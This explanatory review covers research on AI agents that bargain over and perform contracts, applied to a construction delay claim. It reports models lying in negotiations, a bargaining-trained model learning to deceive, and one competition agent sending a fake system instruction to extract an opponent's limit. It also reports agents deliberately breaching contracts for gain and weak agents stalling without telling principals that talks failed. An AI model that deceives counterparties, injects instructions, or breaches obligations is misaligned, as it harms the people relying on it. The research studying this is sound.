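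In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told models the chance that the game would end after each round, which is 1 − d. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves when that chance was 10%, 77% when it was 25%, and only 2% when it was 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves under the same three conditions. Gemini cooperated less as the game became more likely to end, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least to gain from it, and lost heavily. The researchers ran each tournament only once, and both models are old.

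Other results are mixed. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models cooperated at high rates but hardly responded to the probability of another round, which strongly affects how much people cooperate. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), however, most models, especially those built for reasoning, cooperated more when future rounds counted for more. Newer models may therefore follow the formula more closely than older ones.

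A construction contract usually has a planned completion date, so games with a known last round are a closer match. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in games of mostly ten rounds and told them how many rounds there would be. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 57% of the time. The cooperation rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54% through round nine and then dropped to zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

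The 57% probably understates how often Opus would cooperate with a cooperative partner, because some of the fixed programs it played against always defected, and it cooperated only 4.5% of the time after a defection. The results for the largest models are also imprecise, because each played every opponent only once per game. Newer versions have replaced these models, and Affonso found that a new version can behave very differently from the old one. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to under 2% for GPT-5 Nano.

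If the pattern carried over to contracts, a contractor facing an agent built on a model like Gemini 3 Pro might find it lenient for most of the job and strict over the final account. For that to happen, the agent would have to know when the job was about to end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that had not learned which round was the last kept cooperating at rates of 89% to 95% through round 15. An agent that reads the programme for the works will usually know when the job is due to finish.

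These results may not apply well to missed deadlines. Defecting in the games means taking advantage of a partner, but enforcing a time bar means using a right that both parties agreed to, so a model that would never defect might still enforce every deadline.

### How quickly to give way

Two parties that want to settle still have to move from their opening positions to an agreed sum. Developers of automated negotiators worked on this long before language models. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, designed software agents that bargained over services within British Telecom's process for quoting prices to customers. One of their tactics makes an agent's target depend only on the time left. In simplified form, the contractor's target is

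target = floor + (opening − floor) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/b)),

where t is the current round, T is the last round and b sets the speed of concession. The employer uses the same formula with its ceiling in place of the floor. With b below 1, an agent barely moves until time is nearly up, a style that negotiators call Boulware. With b above 1, it gives most of its ground early.

Suppose the contractor opens at £260,000 and falls towards its floor of £140,000, while the employer opens at £60,000 and rises towards its ceiling of £220,000. They have ten rounds. The table shows their targets, in thousands of pounds, up to the round in which the targets cross.

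| Round | Contractor, b = 0.5 | Employer, b = 0.5 | Contractor, b = 2 | Employer, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 255 | 66 | 206 | 132 |
| 5 | 230 | 100 | 175 | 173 |
| 6 | 217 | 118 | 167 | 184 |
| 8 | 183 | 162 | – | – |
| 9 | 163 | 190 | – | – |

The targets cross between rounds five and six if both sides concede early, and between rounds eight and nine if both concede late. They cross near £174,000 either way, so if both hold out, they only reach the same sum later. The sum is below the £180,000 midpoint because the employer opened further from its limit than the contractor did. If the contractor had opened at the full £300,000, the targets would have crossed at exactly £180,000.

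An agent does gain by holding out against an opponent that concedes early. If the contractor's agent holds out (b = 0.5) and the employer's concedes early (b = 2), the crossing rises to about £196,000. If they swap, it falls to about £155,000. Each principal therefore has a reason to choose a stubborn agent, whatever the other side does.

Conceding late can prevent a deal, though. If a manager ends the talks after round eight, two late conceders are still £21,000 apart and don't settle, even though a wide range of settlements would be acceptable to both. Late concessions also come in large steps, so the settlement depends more on who speaks first. In the model by Faratin and colleagues, an agent accepts an offer that is better for it than the one it was about to make. Two late conceders then settle at about £163,000 if the contractor speaks first in each round and about £183,000 if the employer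 does. With early concessions, the order changes the settlement by only about £2,000.

Faratin and colleagues also describe agents that copy the other side's concessions and agents that combine several tactics. But they designed the model for single encounters. It can account for the time left to negotiate, but not for the months of work that follow the deal.

### Contracts left in the drawer

Many business people seem to settle disputes without calculating whether enforcement would pay. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers at 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. They often settled disputes without looking at the contract, even when it said exactly what should happen. One purchasing agent explained that if you want to do business again, "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other." All ten purchasing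 agents he asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to cancel if they paid the seller's major expenses. Legally, cancelling was a breach that also made them liable for the seller's lost profit.

Macaulay's explanation resembles the formula for v and d. Companies wanted repeat orders, and a lawsuit often led to a "divorce" between them. They also cared about their reputation in the trade. Dealers whose manufacturer had already cancelled their franchise brought perhaps the most common type of contract case to reach the appeal courts. They had lost their investment in showrooms and tools, and had no future business left to protect.

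Legal rights mattered even when nobody mentioned them. Macaulay wrote that it makes a difference whether someone is demanding an acknowledged right or "begging for a favor". A contractor with a late claim is begging for a favour, which is another reason to expect a settlement below the full £180,000.

Macaulay studied mainly manufacturers, warned that his sample might be biased, and left construction for later research. Manufacturers can keep reordering from the same supplier for decades, while a construction contract is meant to end. The popularity of smash and grab adjudications in Britain also suggests that many construction companies do rely on the contract when there is a dispute.

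### When enforcement causes resentment

An employer who enforces a deadline loses the contractor's cooperation only if the contractor resents it, and there is a reasonable argument that the contractor might not. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) distinguishes performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which a court cannot. The paper assumes that people who feel shortchanged keep to the letter and withhold the rest, which it calls shading. For example, a contractor might stop helping with last-minute problems, or an employer might quibble over details or pay slowly.

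In their model, each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100, the seller can supply it at no cost, and the contract leaves the price open. The buyer feels entitled to a price of 0 and the seller to 100. Whatever price they settle on, their grievances add up to 100. If each unit of grievance leads to shading that costs the other side θ, a number between 0 and 1, their combined loss is 100θ. They can avoid this loss by fixing the price at the start, when competition makes it look fair.

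The same calculation applies to the late drawing. If each party feels entitled to its preferred end of the £80,000 settlement range, even an amicable settlement costs them £20,000 in shading at θ = 0.25.

The theory implies that enforcing a time bar should cause little resentment if the contract plainly gives nothing for a late claim, because the contractor has no better outcome to feel entitled to. FIDIC's 2017 form is more lenient because it lets the Engineer excuse a late notice. But this allows two outcomes, and each party can feel entitled to a different one, so on this theory the more lenient clause could cause more resentment.

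Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in an experiment also called *Contracts as Reference Points*, found some support for the theory. Flexible contracts led to significant shading among participants, and rigid ones to much less. Hart and Moore call their behavioural assumptions strong and accept that things other than the contract can shape what people feel entitled to.

The people on a site may judge a refusal by how the parties have behaved rather than by the signed terms. If nobody has enforced the 28-day limit for a year and a half, the contractor will probably feel cheated when the employer suddenly does, however clear the clause is. An employer that enforces the limit from the first month probably loses less goodwill each time. On this view, an agent that switches from lenient to strict near the end would do more damage than one that had always been strict.

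### What an agent has to be told

Many of the restraints Macaulay found depend on personal contact. Salesmen had to face angry customers, and some had dealt with the same purchasing agent for up to 25 years, in relationships that included dinners and Christmas gifts. An AI agent has no such ties, but its principal can give it a substitute, such as a record of past favours or an estimate of future work.

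Even an agent's impatience may have to come from its instructions. Deng and colleagues told some agents to be patient and told others that they were busy and wanted to close quickly. Using the economist Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining formula, they estimated that the patient agents behaved as if a deal kept 59% of its value when delayed by one round, and the busy agents as if it kept 28%.

In the late-drawing example, if the contractor makes the first offer and both parties know the range, Rubinstein's formula gives

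price = 140 + 80 × (1 − δₑ) / (1 − δ꜀δₑ)

in thousands of pounds, where δₑ and δ꜀ are the shares of value that the employer and the contractor keep after a round's delay. Two patient agents settle at about £190,000. If only the employer's agent is in a hurry, the price rises to about £209,000, so a sentence about being busy costs the employer £19,000. Deng and colleagues did not test such a mixed pair, so this is an extrapolation, and from an old model.

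They also had to tell the agents firmly not to treat a limit as a target. In early versions, agents sometimes aimed for the lowest acceptable price. A contractor's agent that made this mistake would seek £140,000 when it could have got £180,000.

Agents might also lack some harmful motives. Macaulay found that a manager who felt cheated might sue "to get even", even when the expected costs exceeded the gains. An agent has no pride to defend, so it may drop a hopeless claim more readily. But models can retaliate without being told to. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after only 0.3% of its opponent's defections. Models can also show unprompted restraint, as Opus did in the last round. A principal that leaves v and d out of the mandate therefore gets whatever disposition the model's training produced, which may change with the next version.

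Even if the employer's AI agent, rather than a person, rejects the £300,000 claim, the contractor's site manager will still hear about it and may resent it enough to stop doing favours. The agent can find the saving from enforcement in the claim file, but the £15,000 a month is unlikely to appear in any record, so someone has to estimate it.

That estimate could depend heavily on who makes it. In the companies that Macaulay studied, sales staff opposed holding customers to the exact terms of a contract, while finance staff tended to support it. An agent instructed by the finance department will probably enforce more deadlines than one instructed by sales staff, who have to win the next job.

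## Do AI agents reach agreement when they bargain with each other?

In the largest experiments, AI agents that bargain with each other nearly always reach agreement. But these experiments are mostly about sales, in which both sides gain from a deal and get little or nothing without one. The contractor with the £300,000 claim can go to adjudication instead, so an agent that always agrees could give away its principal's money.

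### Bargaining over a supply contract

For *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, a buyer resells it for 60, and their agents must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both sides earn nothing if they fail to agree. The hidden information makes the game somewhat like a construction claim, because a contractor usually knows more than the employer about what a delay cost.

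In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed in 98.9% of them and captured 95.4% of the profit that the best possible contract would have produced. They took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would take 1.25.

Those rational bargainers finish quickly because their offers reveal what they know. If the buyer opens, its offer fits its true demand and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts the offer, while a low-demand buyer refuses it and makes a counter-offer that ends the negotiation in round two. The language models acting as sellers opened with about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand. Liang and Xu attribute much of the delay to these opening offers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because negotiations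 that the buyer opened took just as long.

It is unclear how much the extra rounds would cost a company. The agents were told in their prompts that profits shrink with every round, and on those terms they kept only 66.2% of the available profit, against 96.4% for rational bargainers. But a round between agents takes seconds, so the delay would matter mainly if a manager had to approve each offer. The best models also took the longest, at 3.25 rounds, and captured 98.9% of the profit, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%.

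### Which model acts for which side

How two agents split the profit depends heavily on which company made them. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer took an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, the buyer took 91%. These differences persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language does not explain them.

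Liang and Xu also paired the three companies' best models with each other, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement. The last column below applies the seller's share to the £140,000 to £220,000 settlement range for the late drawing, treating the contractor as the seller. These figures only illustrate the size of the differences, since nobody has tested these models on such a claim.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Seller's share of the profit | Same share of the settlement range |
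|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 57% | £186,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | £177,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 41% | £173,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max | 39% | £171,000 |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 34% | £167,000 |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini 3 Pro | 21% | £157,000 |

Qwen3-Max did well as a buyer and badly as a seller. A main contractor has both roles, since it claims from the employer and pays its subcontractors, so it might do better with a different model for each. The figures for particular models will go out of date quickly, though, and Liang and Xu recommend testing the exact pairing in simulation before relying on it.

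When two models from the same company bargain, the stronger one usually gets more of the profit. GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the profit when it sold to the smaller GPT-5 mini. When they swapped roles, GPT-5 mini kept 48%. GPT-5.2 got its larger share partly by holding out longer.

Project Deal showed a similar gap with real belongings. Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude agents trade for them without human approval of any deal. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel versions in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

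The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred their Haiku results. A commercial manager who reads an agent's settlements one at a time may also fail to notice that the agent is weak, because each settlement looks reasonable alone. Running the same claim through two models would show the difference.

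In Project Deal, the agents had more than 500 items to trade and could move on to someone else when talks stalled. A contractor with a claim can settle it only with the employer, so Project Deal doesn't provide an agreement rate that would apply to a contract.

### What the instructions change

In Deng and colleagues' experiment, busy agents behaved less patiently than those with time to spare. Liang and Xu specified patience as a number in the prompt. At 0.9, a deal loses 10% of its value with each further round, and at 0.4 it loses 60%. Buyers took 70.9% of the profit when they were the patient side and 40.2% when the seller was. In theory, a patient buyer should get 91% and an impatient one 13%, but the results for all nine models were closer to an even split.

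Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single influence on the split, but their analysis explained only about 15% of the total variation in buyers' shares. Patience was responsible for 90% of that explained portion. The analysis also grouped models by capability without including the provider. When models bargained with their own copies, changing the provider moved the average share about as much as changing the patience setting did, but patience mattered more when different companies' models met.

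A company can set this number in its agent's prompt to any value, regardless of what a delay really costs it. When the principal lost little by waiting, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, with a prompt that stated the true figure. But five of the nine did better as buyers when the prompt made them less patient than their principal. The buyers' result contradicts the usual theory, in which the more patient side wins a larger share, so a company would have to test the setting on its own model. Each agent also knew the other's figure, which a company would normally keep secret, and Liang and Xu changed only one side's setting at a time.

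Tone matters too, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). People competed to write prompts for negotiating agents, which then faced one another in more than 180,000 negotiations. Some were over a single price, such as that of a chair. Others covered several terms of a tenancy or a job offer, so each side could give way on what mattered less to it. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, so the differences between them came from the prompts. A language model scored each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs, and for dominance.

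Warm agents reached agreement significantly more often in both kinds of negotiation. When there were several terms to settle, they also earned more points and created more value for the two sides together, but this was because fewer of their talks failed. When talks ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and created no more value, while dominant agents claimed more.

Two entries show how these traits combine. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it earned little. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the best terms, and it did well both at reaching deals and at profiting from them. Since entrants wrote their own prompts, the warm prompts may have differed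 from the rest in other ways, such as how carefully entrants prepared them.

Another agent in the competition did well with a trick that would hardly work on a person. It sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. If the contractor's agent obeyed such a message, the employer's agent would learn that the contractor would accept £140,000. The opposing agents gave the agent that used this trick some of the lowest ratings in the competition, but each negotiation was a one-off, so they had no later chance to punish it.

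Anthropic found that instructions had much less effect. Some participants in Project Deal asked for hard bargaining, but their agents neither sold more items nor got significantly better prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices these participants set. The results may not conflict, because Anthropic's participants described a style in a short interview, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues' entrants tested and revised whole strategies, and Liang and Xu changed the payoffs. "Negotiate hard" may be too vague to change much, and a mandate with an opening figure and a reason for it probably has more effect.

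### Agents compared with people

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three for real money. Each player valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. Groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents then played from the same starting positions. The Bayesian agents are programs written for this one game that estimate what the chips are worth to the other players and revise the estimates after every acceptance or refusal.

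In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the maximum possible gain and OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80%.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. Language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other language models usually accepted. Many of these offers would have earned the proposer almost nothing or lost it money. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and had many offers refused, but still came out ahead.

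Qian and colleagues warn that models with this habit could give away too much when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in a dispute over a fixed sum. The worry is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because language models played only against language models. Both models in the study, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in exercises from a business school's negotiation course. In one exercise, a job offer with several terms to settle, 23 pairs of students achieved an average of 87.4% of the greatest joint value, while pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0%, significantly less than the students, but rose to 90.3% with added software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. GPT-5 also negotiated directly against students, mostly with similar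 software, and did at least as well as they did. About 92% of those 144 sessions ended in a deal.

Finding good trades between several terms could be useful in a claim. The contractor whose drawing came late wants three extra weeks as well as money. If the employer doesn't need the plant on the original date, it can grant the time in exchange for paying less. An agent that bargains only over the £300,000 would miss that settlement.

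The same models often lied. The lie rate, as judged by a language model, was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but far lower for xAI's models. Lying doesn't seem to mean that agents exploit private knowledge well. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which tested five models, the party that knew less gained from its ignorance, the opposite of what game theory predicts. But when the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more from bargaining, it learned to deceive. A company that trained its claims agent to recover more money might also teach it to deceive.

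### Deals the agent should have refused

Some of the agreements in these experiments lost money for one side. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract with a negative expected profit, but the weakest group of models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the best models. When the best models from different companies met, three of the 1,440 deals lost money, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

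Nearly all the failures in the weakest group came from two models that don't reason step by step before they answer. GPT-4o mini agreed to loss-making deals in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. The third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason, and its rate was 2.9%. The two worst models were also the oldest, which may partly explain their results. Liang and Xu recommend a separate automatic check of each deal's profit for models at this level.

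Buyers made these mistakes 5.1% of the time and sellers 1.4%. A seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs, while a buyer has to estimate its income from uncertain demand. In a claim, both agents have the harder task, because each has to estimate the outcome of adjudication. A current model should easily work out that £140,000 is the contractor's limit if it is given the 60% chance of winning, but it might get that percentage wrong if it has to estimate it.

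*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) had nine older models haggle over cars, electronics and property. The buyer had a budget and the seller knew the wholesale cost. Some budgets were deliberately set below that cost, so the right outcome in those cases was no deal. Qwen2.5-7B broke these limits most often, going over budget as a buyer in 11.8% of cases and selling below cost in 7.9%. OpenAI's o3 went over budget in 2.7% and sold below cost in 0.5%.

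Agents with money to spare also bargained less. Buyers whose budget was well above the retail price got discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than buyers with the tightest budgets. Some paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it. An employer that authorises its agent to pay up to £220,000 may therefore pay more to settle than one that authorises £180,000, even if both tell the agent to pay as little as possible.

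Some weak buyer agents had the opposite fault. They kept asking for a lower price after the seller had given its final one, until they reached the 30-round limit. When negotiating a real claim, such an agent could use up the whole period for reaching agreement without telling its principal that the talks had failed.

*PieArena* used this kind of test to choose its models. It started with 326 and kept the 13 that reliably walked away from a negotiation with no acceptable deal and met its other requirements. Its results therefore describe agents that can refuse a bad deal. A company could apply the same test before giving an agent authority to settle.

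### Why a claim is harder to settle than a sale

In Liang and Xu's game, any profitable contract is better than none. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, an agent that failed to reach a deal got nothing in the price negotiations and 500 points out of a possible 3,500 in the others. In games like these, an agent that agrees to almost anything profitable will usually do well.

In a disputed claim, the idle weeks have already cost the contractor money, and the parties are arguing over how much of that loss the employer should bear. If they settle, they jointly gain only the £80,000 they would have spent on the dispute and whatever goodwill they preserve.

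The option of adjudication can change which agent is better for the contractor. Suppose a tough agent settles 80% of claims like this one at £180,000, and a warm agent settles 95% at £170,000. If the contractor got nothing without a settlement, the warm agent would bring in an average of £161,500 per claim and the tough one £144,000. But the contractor expects £140,000 after costs from adjudication when a claim doesn't settle, which raises the averages to £172,000 for the tough agent and £168,500 for the warm one. These figures leave out the value of a contractor and employer still being able to work together, which could favour the warm agent.

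Sometimes the parties disagree so much about their chances of winning that no settlement would be acceptable to both. Agents that settled anyway would be overriding at least one principal's view of the evidence. That could be sensible if the agent had read the site diaries and found its principal too optimistic. But the agents might also settle because of the habit of conceding that Qian and colleagues found, and the agreement rate would be the same in both cases.

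Agents may also respond too little to a change in bargaining power. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with people and found that people adapted to the situation, while the models started from the extremes of the possible range and aimed for fixed points regardless of leverage. Liang and Xu's even splits are consistent with this. If the contractor's late notice made its claim almost worthless, an employer's agent that still aimed for the middle of the old range would pay about £180,000 for it.

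People find it harder to settle disputes than to make deals. *KODIS* (2025), a collection of role-played disputes between an online buyer and seller, reports that about 18% ended with one side walking away, compared with 3.5% in a comparable set of conversations about making a deal. The participants lost a cash bonus if they failed to agree. In the disputes that failed, sellers tended to answer the buyer's anger with their own, and the buyer then became angrier.

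The closest experiment with agents on both sides uses that same dispute. The buyer has paid $75 for a basketball jersey for a terminally ill nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. They argue over a refund, their negative reviews of each other and who should apologise. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) had language models play both parties and counted how often a conversation ended with someone walking away:

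| Who played both sides | Share ending in a walk-away | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 |

Three of the four models failed to reach agreement more often than people did, and one failed more than half the time. This is the best reason to doubt that the 98.9% agreement rate would carry over to claims, but it is weak evidence about construction. Newer models have replaced all four, and the prompts gave each agent a personality to act out and a list of priorities. A claims agent would have no reason to act angry, and it would work from a contract and a large file of records instead of a list of priorities.

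Most research on legal disputes adds a third participant. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) uses agents to play the parties in mediations based on real civil disputes. According to *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey of the field, these simulations can produce "surface consensus", which suggests that the parties sometimes only appear to agree. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) and *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) study language models acting as a neutral third party. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) uses the jersey dispute again to compare how personality affects models and people.

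As of 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which agents for both parties try to settle a contract claim on the evidence, with adjudication or court as the alternative. Such an experiment would need to use claims of known strength, including some hopeless ones, and compare each settlement with an adjudicator's likely award.

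## Do agents keep a contract when breaking it pays?

AI agents often don't keep a contract when breaking it pays, at least in experiments where nobody can make them. Two studies from 2026 test AI agents when keeping a bargain costs their principal money. ContractSim follows a supply contract from negotiation to the last payment. A hold-up game tests whether a seller will spend money on a buyer's needs before the two have settled a price. Neither study includes a court or an adjudicator, so both show how agents behave when there is very little to enforce the contract.

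### A catering contract, week by week

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) builds ContractSim around a customer and a caterer. Their contract runs for 11 weeks. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and in the five even-numbered weeks the caterer buys ingredients, makes pizza, pasta and soup, and delivers them. The customer has $200 to spend, and the caterer starts with $20 or $40. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, part of an order may fail to arrive, and stock spoils. Only the caterer sees these problems.

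Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol first negotiated the contract, reaching agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, about the same rate as in Liang and Xu's game. But 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. In the version with the most uncertainty and the least money to be made, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that conceded gradually, using the formula Faratin and colleagues devised in the 1990s, reached better contracts than the models.

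The agents also left out terms on what should happen if a delivery fell short. They added such terms when the researchers suggested it, but this did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

To test performance separately from negotiation, the researchers prepared 180 contracts of their own and gave each one to a fresh agent. A program played the other party, so no model faced another model in this part of the study. The researchers used three programs:

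- The *complier* keeps the contract and earns what it can within that limit. As a customer it pays on schedule even if nothing arrives. As a caterer it makes the most profitable purchase that leaves at least a 95% chance of meeting its obligations, or the safest purchase if none is that safe.
- The *exploiter* pays nothing as a customer and delivers nothing as a caterer. Against a customer who always pays, this is the caterer's most profitable strategy, because its income stays the same and any ingredients it buys are a waste of money.
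- The *conditional complier* behaves like the complier until the other party breaks the contract, and then stops performing for good.

Each model played both roles against all three programs on all 180 contracts, which makes 3,240 games. The programs also played each other in 1,620 games for comparison, bringing the total to 4,860 performance games.

### How often the models broke the contract

The most useful results come from the games against the conditional complier, a partner that keeps the contract as long as the agent does. The table shows how often each model defected unilaterally, meaning that it broke the contract when the other party had kept it. The last column is the product of the two before it, so it is approximate.

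| Model and role | Games with unilateral defection | Share of defections judged deliberate | Deliberate defections as a share of all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 44% | 96% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 27% | 90% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5, caterer | 42% | 89% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, caterer | 29% | 50% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, caterer | 16% | 28% | 4% |

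In the same position, the conditional complier never defected first as a customer, but it did so in 2.8% of games as a caterer because of bad luck with its supplies.

Breaking the contract usually paid. GPT-5.6 Sol finished about $22 ahead of the program as a customer, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $5 more than the program as caterers. When Sajja and colleagues removed the gains from weeks in which an agent had broken the contract, every model did worse than the program in both roles, so the models' advantage came from their breaches.

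Which model is more trustworthy depends on the role it plays. Gemini was the most reliable caterer but broke nearly half its contracts as a customer, while Claude was the most reliable customer and the least reliable caterer. A main contractor is both a supplier and a customer, so it would have to test its agent in both roles.

### The last payment

GPT-5.6 Sol typically made five payments and withheld the sixth. By week 11 all the food has arrived, so the caterer has nothing left to withhold in return. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma games, Gemini 3 Pro similarly cooperated until the last round and then stopped.

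The caterer might deter a customer from doing this by threatening to stop deliveries after a breach, but only while it still has deliveries to make. It could also refuse to sign if it expected the breach, but it has reason to refuse only if the breach would leave it worse off than having no contract. Neither threat is likely to deter a small breach at the very end. In one of the contracts, for example, the customer owes $180 and the last payment is only $6, so a caterer that expected to lose the $6 would probably sign anyway.

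The same contract gives the caterer an even better opportunity to profit by breaking it. By week 7 the customer has paid $173, and the caterer still has to make two of its five deliveries. The ingredients for those deliveries cost at least $32. A caterer with no ingredients in stock could stop delivering, give up the remaining $7 and be at least $25 better off. Claude Opus 5 reasoned this way in a game the researchers describe. It delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately broke the contract.

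In construction, the employer is in the customer's position at the final account. The work is complete, so the contractor can no longer slow down or stop. It can go to adjudication, but the adjudicator's fee alone typically exceeds £12,000. If an employer's agent held back £10,000, the contractor might not pursue it. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have tested agents on a final account.

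### Deliberate breaches and mistakes

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, classified each agent's first unilateral defection as deliberate, a failure of planning or a misreading of the contract. It based each label on the agent's reasoning from the week of the defection and the agent's record of orders, deliveries and payments.

On average, 94% of the customers' defections were deliberate. None came from bad planning, since the customer had the money and paying a scheduled sum needs no planning. The caterers' defections had more varied causes. About two thirds of Gemini's were planning failures, in which it meant to deliver but ran short of ingredients or cash. GPT-5.6 Sol misread the contract in 18% of its defections as a caterer, wrongly believing that it was complying or that the contract excused it.

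One model assigned these labels in a single pass. They also leave out 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 defections as a customer, because its reasoning in those games was unusable. The finding that customers mostly knew what they were doing probably holds, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi et al., 2026), by contrast, leading models broke their public promises in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly for their own gain. The scenarios were one-shot games in which agents announced what they would do before doing it. When the models broke a promise, their written reasoning usually showed no sign that they had noticed. The ContractSim agents had the full contract in their instructions and a payment schedule to follow, which may have made a breach harder to overlook. Still, a company that searches its agent's reasoning for an intention to break a contract could miss many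 breaches.

### Easier contracts did not help

An agent might also break a contract because its terms are too hard to meet. A careful caterer could complete the hardest of the 180 contracts about 55% of the time and the easiest about 95% of the time. Some contracts also had forgiving terms that let the caterer substitute one dish for another, carry a shortfall over to the next delivery, or accept a deduction from its next payment.

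Neither change reduced unilateral defection in the versions with uncertain supplies. Sajja and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not explain the breaches. But their result averages over all three models, and Gemini's defections as a caterer were mostly planning failures, so easier terms might have helped Gemini without changing the average much. The models that broke contracts deliberately would still have a motive to do so under a longer deadline or a more tolerant clause.

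The description of the business seemed to matter more. The researchers rewrote one version of the game as a hotel-cleaning contract and as a contract for AI computing services, multiplying the sums by 100 and 1,000 but keeping the structure the same. Across both roles and all three programs, Claude Opus 5's rate of unilateral defection rose from 32% in catering to 44% in hotel cleaning and 57% in AI services. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 58% to 70% between catering and AI services, while Gemini's stayed between 23% and 27%. It is unclear whether the change of business or the larger sums caused the increases. Either way, a rate measured in the catering game could be a poor guide to how an agent would treat a £300,000 construction claim.

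The models usually protected themselves by ceasing to perform when the other party broke the contract first, which they did in 89.5% to 100% of games. Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to react. As a caterer, it lost an average of $19.60 to a customer that never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. The contracts expressly allowed a party to stop for good after a breach. Construction contracts are usually less permissive, and a contractor's agent that stopped work as soon as one payment was short could put its own principal in breach.

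### What one sentence in the mandate can do

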